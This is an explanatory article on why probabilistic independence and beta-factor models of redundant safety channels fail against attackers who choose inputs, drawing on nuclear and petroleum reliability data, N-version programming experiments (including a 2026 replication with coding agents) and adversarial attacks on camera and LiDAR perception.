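# Why intelligent adversaries invalidate probabilistic independence and beta-factor failure models

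## What do independence and the beta factor claim about redundant channels?

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving several components the same safety function, so that the function survives when one of them fails. A chemical plant may have two shutdown valves on the same pipe, and an automated car may look for pedestrians with both a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers justify the extra cost by arguing that if one component rarely fails, two should hardly ever fail together. To estimate the probability of joint failure, they either multiply the components' failure probabilities, which is correct when the failures are independent, or adjust that product with a "beta factor", an allowance for causes that affect all the components at once.

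Reliability engineers developed both calculations for worn parts, maintenance mistakes and bad weather. Unlike these causes, an attacker can choose the conditions in which the components have to work. Whether the calculations still hold against an attacker depends on what engineers assume when they use them.

### Channels, votes and demands

A channel is one of several components that can each perform the same safety function. In a one-out-of-two system (1oo2), either channel alone can trigger the safe response, so the function fails only when both channels fail. However, a false alarm in either channel can also stop the plant. A two-out-of-three system (2oo3) acts when any two channels agree, so one false alarm cannot stop the plant and one dead channel cannot disable the protection, but two dead channels can.

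A demand is one occasion that calls for the safety function, with its particular inputs and conditions: a pressure spike on a freezing morning, say, or a pedestrian who steps out at dusk in the rain. The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands in ordinary use. The same car has one profile in Arizona and a different one in Bergen. Each channel has a failure region, the set of demands on which it fails, and in a 1oo2 system the overlap of the two regions is the shared failure region, where the system as a whole fails. (In a 2oo3 system, an overlap between any two channels is enough.)

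The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a channel or system fails when a demand arrives. If Q is the operational profile and F₁ and F₂ are the two channels' failure regions, the channels have PFDs of Q(F₁) and Q(F₂). The 1oo2 pair has a PFD of Q(F₁ ∩ F₂), the probability that a demand in ordinary use falls in both regions. The pair can therefore become less safe without any change to either channel if it moves to a place where demands that make both channels fail are more common.

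Engineers sort failures by origin. A random failure is a hardware failure caused by physical wear or chance, and engineers describe it with a rate per hour. A systematic failure comes from a design fault, such as a programming error, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail by choosing its inputs or altering its channels.

### The independence calculation

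Two channels are independent when the probability that both fail equals the product of their individual failure probabilities: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in 1,000,000. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a guide that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored in the late 1980s, gives the same equation and also requires that the failure of one component have no causal relation to the state of any other.

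The equation tightly constrains how much the channels' failures overlap. If each channel fails on 1,000 of a million equally likely demands, independence requires that exactly one demand defeats both. But the separate figures are just as compatible with an overlap of 1,000 demands, in which case the second channel adds nothing, or with no overlap at all. Testing one channel at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Testing the pair could, but observing a one-in-a-million event takes several million demands, which is much of the reason engineers multiply the separate figures instead.

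Dependence between failures can be negative or positive. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, give the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. When one is down for repair, the other runs in a better environment and becomes less likely to fail. With such negative dependence, the product of the individual failure probabilities would overestimate the probability that both fail. Rausand adds that positive dependence, where one failure makes the other more likely, usually matters most in practice, and there the product is an underestimate.

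### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one cause. Rausand splits the cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed with it. He notes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance crew, procedures, room or environment. In his example, rising humidity in a production room threatens all of its gas detectors, although they need not fail on the same day.

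Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures*, date the first guideline on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 1988, the NRC reviewed about two dozen later plant risk studies and reported that dependent events of various types consistently dominated both plant risk and system unavailability. This was partly because redundancy had worked so well against single, independent equipment failures that shared failures made up much of what remained.

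Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, proposed the simplest remedy, the beta-factor model; textbooks usually cite the conference paper of 1975. The model has one new parameter. Take a channel with failure rate λ and split the rate into two parts:

- (1−β)λ, for failures that strike this channel alone;
- βλ, for failures that strike all the channels together.

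Beta is the assumed fraction of a channel's failures that hit every channel at once. If β is 5%, one in twenty of a channel's failures disables the whole redundant group, however many channels it has. Rausand calls such a failure complete, or "lethal", and distinguishes it from a partial failure, which disables only some channels. The basic beta-factor model omits partial failures, which reliability engineers represent in models with more parameters.

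A worked example shows how much the parameter matters. Suppose a valve or detector fails silently, so that nobody learns of the failure until the next scheduled test or a real emergency. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous undetected failures and τ the interval between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that a single channel is already dead is about λt, and the average over the interval is λτ/2. For two independent channels with the same test date, the chance that both are dead is about (λt)², which averages to (λτ)²/3. Now bring in beta. The separate failures must coincide, so they contribute the squared term, while the common failures disable the pair as if it were a single channel:

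PFD(1oo2) ≈ ((1−β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

This approximation leaves out repair time and the failures that a channel's own diagnostics catch. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours), it gives these values:

| Arrangement | PFD | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 demands |
| Two channels, no common cause | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 demands |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 demands |
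| Three channels, any one sufficient, β = 5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,600 demands |

A beta of 5% makes the pair about nine times worse than the independent calculation. The common-cause term supplies 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the total 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 90%, and a third channel barely helps because it doesn't reduce that term. Better components also help less than the independent calculation predicts, because cutting λ by a factor of ten divides the squared term by a hundred but the common-cause term only by ten. Once beta is above a percent or so, the PFD of the pair in this example is close to β times the PFD of one channel, so the benefit of redundancy depends mainly on the size of beta.

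There is a wrinkle in the "no common cause" row. Multiplying the two channels' average PFDs gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter below the 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ in the table. The channels fail independently at every moment, but they share a test date, so both are most likely to be dead late in the year. Averaged over the year, their failures are correlated. (Separately written programs can be correlated in a similar way, when the same inputs are hard for all of them.)

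### Where the value of beta comes from

Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a checklist for estimating beta. An analyst awards points for defences such as separation (for example, separate cable routes and cabinets), diversity (deliberate differences between channels, meant to keep them from failing together), simple and mature designs, analysis of past failures, staff training and control of the environment. The analyst then looks up the total in a table to find beta. For sensors and for final elements such as valves, beta runs from 1% for the best-defended systems to 10% for the worst; for logic units the range is 0.5% to 5%. Frequent automatic self-tests also earn credit, since in cases like Rausand's damp room they may catch the first failure before the cause reaches the second channel.

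Field data suggest higher values. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, and its team decided for each failure, from the written description and talks with operating staff, whether it was independent or had a shared cause. Until then, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain, the petroleum industry had mostly taken its betas from expert judgement and from nuclear figures. Their suggested replacements are two to four times as high:

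| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Earlier beta | Suggested beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

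Of 795 dangerous failures, 211 (27%) belonged to a common-cause event. The suggested betas are lower than that share, which is reasonable because when one cause makes three of a platform's hundred valves fail, that does not show that any particular pair would have failed together. In the worked example above, raising beta from 5% to 12% increases the pair's PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

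Their averages combine widely varying results. Some installations had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups, while others had a disproportionate share, and a few of the counts are small. For this reason they also supply checklists that operators can use to adjust the generic beta to local conditions.

The nuclear industry had found similar uncertainty in its numbers. In a European benchmark exercise of 1984–85, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. According to NRC, the choice among the established common-cause models made little difference once the teams agreed on the qualitative analysis and read the data in the same way. The main uncertainties came from collecting and interpreting the event reports. The definition of a common-cause event also varies between industries. In Rausand's collection of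 definitions, the nuclear one covers two or more component faults from a shared cause within a short time, while the process industry's is narrower because it also requires the system to fail as a result. Analysts who use different definitions can therefore get different betas from the same logbook.

### Which causes beta covers, and whether sabotage is one

When analysts know that two pumps depend on the same power supply, they model the loss of that supply as a separate event instead of including it in beta. Beta covers the remaining shared causes, which are too numerous or too obscure to list individually. The NRC accordingly defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not explicitly included in the model.

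The guide sorts root causes into four general types: hardware faults, human errors, environmental stresses inside the plant and external events. Its more detailed cause codes include design and construction errors, defective procedures, fire, moisture, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The human causes include "accidental action", and the abnormal stresses include "human-caused external event". Sabotage has no code, though NRC does not rule it out. An analyst could arguably classify it as "other", or under the glossary's mention of "improper interference of a person" as a reason for a component being unavailable.

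The rules for whole-plant risk studies make the exclusion explicit. A standard from the American Nuclear Society, ANS (2007), states that it and two companion standards together cover all potential accident initiators at full power and expressly leave out only purposeful security threats such as sabotage. This exclusion concerns the scope of a risk study, not beta itself, but an analyst who follows those standards will not be looking for deliberate damage when choosing a beta.

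The definitions also involve chance. NRC measures a system's unavailability when a "randomly occurring" event requires it, and describes a shock, the sudden stress that can fail several components together, as an event at a random point in time. Hauge and colleagues group the shared causes they found in field data under design properties, environmental control, and operation, maintenance and modification. A beta estimated from such records measures how often accidents and errors overcome redundancy. An analyst could choose a larger beta with attackers in mind, even 100%, but the records give no basis for deciding how large it should be.

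### From valves to cameras and LiDAR

Developers of automated driving adopted the independence calculation because road testing is so slow. A developer would need on the order of a billion hours of driving to show that a perception system makes a dangerous mistake no more than once in a billion hours. With two independent subsystems, either of which is enough for safety, each needs to fail no more than once in about 31,600 hours, the square root of a billion.

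Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, uses this argument for a design it markets as True Redundancy. One subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone and the other with radar and LiDAR, and each can work without the other. The company argues that because the subsystems are independent, validating them takes roughly the square root of the data that a single fused system would require.

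This argument has some merit. Glare that blinds a camera affects radar much less, and sensors that rely on different physics should share fewer weaknesses than two identical valves from one factory. But the argument only works if the two subsystems have very few failures in common. With one hour of driving as the unit and a beta of 5%, the pair fails about once in 630,000 hours, over a thousand times more often than the target. To meet the target of one failure in a billion hours, the share of failures common to both subsystems must stay below about one in 31,600, or 0.003%. The lowest beta in the IEC 61508 table, 0.5%, is more than 150 times as large.

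That comparison is a little unfair to the car, because the table covers industrial hardware and Rausand notes that many common-cause models assume complete symmetry between channels, which a camera and a LiDAR lack. The argument also works without exact independence, as long as the joint failure probability is at most some constant c times the product of the individual probabilities. With c = 10, each subsystem must reach one failure in 100,000 hours instead of one in 31,600, which is still far less demanding than one in a billion. But c has to be established, and road tests of each subsystem alone can't do that, just as the million-demand example left the size of the overlap unknown. The constant also depends on the operational profile. An estimate from one fleet applies to the weather, traffic and light on that fleet's roads. Heavy fog or spray, which can degrade cameras and LiDAR together,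 may be rare there and common elsewhere.

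## Why do separately built channels fail together even without an attacker?

Two channels that share no component, maintenance crew or power supply can still fail together because the same demands are difficult for both. Fog, for example, is difficult for both a camera and a LiDAR. Researchers worked out the theory of such failures for software, where engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

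### From worn parts to design faults

A second pump protects against wear because the two pumps usually wear out at different times, but a second copy of a program does not protect against a programming error, because both copies contain the error and both fail on the input that triggers it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that such systematic failures still occur at random, because nobody can predict when the triggering demand will recur. Engineers can therefore give a program a probability of failure on demand (PFD), as they do for a valve.

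The usual defence against design faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same requirements and the system compares their outputs or takes a vote. By the mid-1980s the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two such programs, and Swedish State Railways used a pair around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between them turned the signals red. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent, conjectured that independent programming efforts would make two versions unlikely to err at the same point. If "unlikely" meant statistically independent, engineers could multiply the two programs' PFDs.

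### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why developing programs separately doesn't make them fail independently. Their model considers all the programs that different teams might write for the same job. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on demand x. A finished program either fails on x or doesn't, so θ(x) is the chance, before anyone has seen the code, that a team will produce one that fails there. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an aircraft under computer control, for which a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in perfect conditions.

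Now take two teams, A and B, that never communicate. On a given demand x their programs fail with probabilities θA(x) and θB(x), and because the teams work separately, both programs fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). To get the overall figure, weight each demand by its probability P(x) in the operational profile and add up:

P(A and B fail) = Σ P(x) θA(x) θB(x)

Let QA and QB be the channels' average failure probabilities, so that QA = Σ P(x) θA(x) and likewise for B. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

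P(A and B fail) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

The first term is the independence calculation. The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In Eckhardt and Lee's version, both teams have the same difficulty function, so the covariance is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel's program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all demands, or once in 1,000. If the channels failed independently, they would fail together once in a million demands. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or once in 10,000, a hundred times more often. If channel A has just failed, the demand must have been hard, so B's chance of failing on it is one in ten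 instead of one in 1,000.

Littlewood applies the same reasoning to hardware, following an earlier model by Hughes. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for all pumps of that type, so the second pump is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, where each set of conditions makes either every pump fail or none, the second pump doesn't improve reliability at all.

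In the hard-demand example a tenth of each channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other, which gives a beta of 10%. Beta may change as the programs improve. If better testing halves the number of hard demands, single and joint failures both halve and beta stays the same. If it instead halves θ on the hard demands, single failures halve, joint failures fall to a quarter, and beta drops to 5%. Littlewood raises the opposite worry, that work on reliability may mostly remove faults found in only one channel, so beta rises as the channels improve. He found little hard evidence either way.

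### Can diversity do better than independence?

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so have different difficulty functions, where a demand that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. If 1% of demands in the example are hard only for A and a different 1% are hard only for B, each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands, but the two never fail together. The covariance is then minus one in a million, which cancels the product of the averages.

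The possibility of negative covariance is the best theoretical argument for pairing sensors or programs that work on different principles. Whether a real pair achieves it depends on the demands. The covariance cannot be negative if both channels become more likely to fail as a single underlying difficulty increases (Ghanem 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*). Dense fog may be such a difficulty for a camera and a LiDAR. The model doesn't give the size of the covariance, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that its parameters are hard to estimate, so someone has to build the channels and measure how their failures vary together.

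### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. It gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same requirements for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to use simulated radar echoes to evaluate 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

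Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independence would have produced about 126 such tests. With independent failures at the programs' individual rates, three or more would have failed together on less than one test in the million. They did so on 704 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

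One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if failures were independent, so a common education doesn't explain the shared failures. Some of the shared mistakes came from a poor grasp of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which the first program also failed.

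Similar mistakes don't always produce joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision, and this fault made programs fail together on only eight tests. Knight and Leveson later reported that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. Redundancy therefore depends on whether the programs' failure regions overlap, regardless of how similar their code is.

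### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. They objected that the programs came from a class project with no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification allowed little diversity. In a UCLA study of six programs, Avizienis and Lyu had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance.

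In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, so counting identical faults can't test it, and that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification reduced diversity because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. They defended their use of students by noting that every university experiment, including UCLA's, had used them. The strongest reply is a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led team that included Kelly used a development method close to UCLA's, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

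The critics were right that one small program cannot settle how much N-version programming helps in general. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it could, and their own data show a benefit. When they combined their programs into two-out-of-three systems, the average system failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 times for a single program, a reduction by a factor of roughly 18. Systems built from independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed about once in a million, so the independence calculation was too optimistic by a factor of nearly 40.

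### The same problem, given to coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and debug programs with little human help, have made the experiment easier to repeat. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Between them the systems ran 23 language models, and each model had to write a version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-test screen.

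| Per million tests | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Failures of the average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Failures of the average two-out-of-three system | about 40 | 131 |

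The excess over independence looks milder in 2026, a factor of 3.7 instead of ten, because this comparison counts a test only once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The published counts of failing triples imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Two programs picked at random would therefore fail together on an average of about 57 tests in a million, more than 500 times as many as independence predicts. This is close to the hard-demand example, with 0.04% of demands hard here and a θ of nearly 0.4 on those.

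Most of these failures come from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller circle, with the two outermost points at opposite ends of its diameter, contains all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems, so changing the vendor or language did little to prevent it. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

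Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all triples never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The benefit is smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from outvoting a single very bad program. Any triple that contains two of the 18 programs with the shared fault still fails on all 419 tests. Choosing the right agent system would have helped more, since none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed. However, a buyer could hardly have known that beforehand.

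The experiment covers one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and the models had overlapping training data. Ghanem mentions a second replication with coding agents from 2026 that also found substantial common failure, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one set-up.

### Why engineers can still estimate the dependence

Engineers can still estimate the probability of joint failure by running the complete system on demands that follow the operational profile and counting its failures, but not by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in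 England completed a test of the larger size. For much rarer failures, the necessary tests take too long. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those levels either.

A measured figure for joint failures holds only for the operational profile, or mix of inputs, used in the test. In the hard-demand example, if the share of hard demands rises from 1% to 5%, joint failures rise from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Knight and Leveson therefore drew their inputs from what Boeing staff considered a realistic profile for the application. Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the range of possible inputs, so their counts would not apply directly to a radar station.

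In ordinary use, engineers can usually meet this condition. Weather, traffic and plant upsets vary with season and place, but nobody steers them into the shared failure region. Operators can record how often each occurs and correct the estimate when a system moves to a new site. As long as no attacker chooses the demands, P(x) stays stable enough for past joint failures to be a reasonable guide to future ones.

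## What changes when an attacker chooses the conditions?

Once an attacker chooses the demands, P(x) no longer describes the conditions that the channels will meet. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes this problem for software in general. A PFD weights each failure by how often users make the demand that triggers it, but attackers can choose inputs in response to the defences, so their demands need not follow the same distribution. A security claim therefore needs worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning as well as a reliability figure.

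### From the average to the maximum

In ordinary use, the probability of joint failure is Σ P(x) θA(x)θB(x), an average over demands. To replace the average, engineers need a threat model, a statement of what they assume an attacker knows, can do and can spend. It determines the reachable set R, the demands that such an attacker can bring about. If the attacker knows both difficulty functions and can pick any demand in R, the probability of joint failure becomes

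max θA(x)θB(x), taken over all x in R

Mixing several demands wouldn't help the attacker, because an average never exceeds its largest term. The expression no longer includes P(x), so a demand that arises once a century counts as much as a daily one.

Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A maintenance team worried only about accidents should therefore fix the 5,000-year faults last. But an attacker who knows what triggers a 5,000-year fault and can produce that trigger has no reason to prefer the five-year one.

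Attackers often control only part of a demand. Somebody who leaves an object on a road doesn't choose the speed of the next car. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define worst-case loss for image classifiers in a way that allows for this: an ordinary image arrives at random, the attacker makes the most damaging change within a size limit, and the loss is averaged over the images. The equivalent for two channels is

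Σ P(x) max θA(x′)θB(x′), with the maximum over x′ in R(x)

where R(x) is the set of demands into which the attacker can turn x. If the attacker can change nothing, R(x) contains only x and the expression reduces to the ordinary average. As the attacker gains control, it approaches the pure maximum.

### A million demands and two channels

In the earlier example, two independent channels each fail on 1,000 of a million equally likely demands, and exactly one demand defeats both. If each channel always responds the same way to the same demand, a random demand has a one-in-a-million probability of defeating both.

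Now suppose an attacker has bought a copy of channel A and worked out its failure region, but knows nothing about channel B. Any of A's 1,000 failing demands will defeat A, and one of them also defeats B, so a pick from the list succeeds once in 1,000 times. An attacker who has studied both channels submits the one shared demand and succeeds every time. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table:

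| Demands that defeat both channels | Random demand | Attacker who knows only A | Attacker who knows A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | never |
| 1 (independence) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | certain |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 | certain |
| 1,000 (identical channels) | 1 in 1,000 | certain | certain |

Raising the overlap from one demand to 50 makes the pair fail 50 times as often in ordinary use, but it makes no difference to an attacker who knows both channels. The success rate of an attacker who knows only A is the share of A's failures that B also suffers. In this example that share is beta, which is 5% when 50 demands overlap. A beta estimated from accidents therefore gives the success rate of an attacker who picks from one channel's failures without knowing which ones the other channel shares.

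Identical copies are the worst arrangement, because an attacker who studies one has studied them all. Littlewood and Strigini report this as the main objection to relying on redundancy in security (*Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, 2004).

Published attacks on automated vehicles mostly target one channel. According to the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an object that an attacker removes from the LiDAR data may still appear in the camera image, which defeats the attack. Of the 59 surveyed attacks on object detection or localization, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' measurements into one estimate. The success rates for the other 55 don't show whether a second sensor would have defeated the attack.

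Whether a second sensor helps also depends on the fusion algorithm. Another survey, *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes algorithms in which one dominant sensor can determine the result, so spoofing that sensor alone corrupts the fused estimate. A system that uses such an algorithm isn't a one-out-of-two pair, even if it has two or more sensors.

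### Why independent channels must share a failure region

The single shared demand in the toy case is a consequence of independence. Let channels A and B fail on the regions F₁ and F₂, and suppose that each region has a positive probability in ordinary use. If the channels are independent, then

Q(F₁ ∩ F₂) = Q(F₁) × Q(F₂) > 0

If two fallible channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities, which is positive. An empty set has probability zero, so F₁ ∩ F₂, the set of demands that defeat both channels, must contain at least one demand. This is true even of very reliable channels. If each fails once in a million demands, the product is one in a trillion, still above zero.

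A pair of channels may give no protection against an attacker even if it fails less often than independence predicts. Suppose there are ten million equally likely demands and each channel fails on 10,000 of them. Independence predicts that both will fail on ten demands. If both actually fail on only one, the pair fails a tenth as often as predicted, but an attacker who knows that demand still succeeds every time.

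If the channels' failure regions are disjoint, an attacker has no single demand that makes both fail. Their joint failure probability is then zero, which is less than the product of their individual failure probabilities, so the channels are negatively dependent. Littlewood and Strigini accordingly write that failure independence is "clearly not the optimum result", and that ideally each channel would work in all the circumstances where the other fails. Engineers who aim for independence are therefore aiming for a property that guarantees there are demands on which both channels fail, which an attacker could find.

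The failure regions also have to be disjoint over every demand the attacker can reach. Q gives no weight to demands that never arise in ordinary use, so two failure regions can overlap there while the measured probability of joint failure is exactly zero. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used optimization to reshape a virtual traffic cone, among other objects, until the perception software of a car with both sensors missed it. Road tests would be very unlikely to include a cone of that shape, so years of driving without a joint failure would have been no evidence that the attack would fail.

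### When joint failure becomes certain

If each channel always responds the same way to the same demand, an attack succeeds when a shared failure region exists, part of it lies in the reachable set, and the attacker finds a demand in that part. Apart from lucky guesses, the probability of joint failure given an attack is then the probability s of finding such a demand, which approaches one as the search becomes more reliable.

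Whether an attacker can reach the region depends on the attacker's tools as well as on the channels. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on driving systems had targeted one type of sensor at a time. Stickers and paint change an object's colour, which affects a camera but barely affects LiDAR. Lasers had fooled LiDAR perception, but nobody had studied whether they could also fool camera perception. An attacker could have combined the two methods, but would have had to synchronize them precisely. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the LiDAR measurements, so one object is enough. This idea widened the range of conditions an attacker could create, although the cars stayed the same.

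The usual case for sensor fusion as a defence assumes that an attacker can't corrupt all the sensors at once. Timing can weaken that assumption too, because an attacker can wait for a foggy night, when some of the sensors already work less well.

An attacker still has to find the demand that causes a failure, and random trials are a poor way to do that. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. A directed search can do far better. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) sets out to explain why image classifiers that withstand random noise fairly well fail under small, deliberately chosen changes.

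Not finding a shared failure is weak evidence that none exists. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attack is informative only to the extent that the attack would find failures if they existed. The paper describes new attacks that dramatically lowered the measured accuracy of defences suspected of merely hiding their weaknesses from the standard attack.

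### Channels that respond differently each time

Many channels are noisy, for example because of electrical interference or because their software uses random numbers. For a noisy channel, θ(x), the probability that it fails on demand x, may lie anywhere between zero and one. If the worst demand defeats A 90% of the time and B 80%, and their noise is unrelated, the attacker succeeds on at most 72% of attempts.

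Noise can even remove the attacker's advantage. Suppose two detectors each miss one signal in 1,000 purely at random, whatever the signal. All signals are then equally hard to detect, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one, and both detectors fail together only once in a million times. The proof above still shows that both can fail on some demand, but not that any demand is certain to make both fail.

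The toy channels and these detectors have the same PFDs and the same joint failure probability in ordinary use, yet an informed attacker always defeats the toy pair and almost never defeats the detectors. The outcomes differ because θ varies across the reachable set for the toy channels but not for the detectors. Neither an average PFD nor a successful test of independence can reveal whether θ varies.

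An attacker who can repeat a demand may overcome the randomness in a defense. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent across attempts, it labels the input correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.9, an attacker who submits the same input 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success.

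A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of resubmission on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same image, this defence was less robust than a version that reused the same noise each time, even with 100 copies per vote.

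An attacker can keep trying only if each attempt takes little money or effort and carries little risk. This is more practical against a spam filter than against a reactor, whose operators would investigate the first attempt. When the attack is an object left on a road, every passing car is a new attempt. In a miniature set-up, Cao and colleagues' printed object evaded both camera and LiDAR detection at 85–90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. If that rate carried over to real roads and each car's position were independent, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of two passing cars would fail to detect the object.

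### Attackers who know only part of the system

An attacker can make joint failure much more likely without seeing either channel. In the earlier example, 1% of demands were hard and each program failed on a tenth of those, so a random demand made both programs fail once in 10,000 times. An attacker who knows only which demands are hard, perhaps from reading the specification, can submit one of them and succeed once in 100 times. The gain is a factor of 100 because hard demands make up one-hundredth of the total, and it would be larger if they were rarer.

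An attacker's ability to choose the conditions changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the number of hard demands makes accidents rarer, but the attacker still succeeds one time in 100 as long as any hard demand remains within reach. Halving each program's chance of failing on a hard demand reduces the attacker's success rate to one time in 400.

A realistic example comes from the experiment with coding agents, in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same inputs, mostly because of one geometrical mistake. An attacker who has read about the mistake and can construct an input that triggers it, but doesn't know which two programs a system runs, would make both fail about 14% of the time, roughly 2,400 times as often as a random input would.

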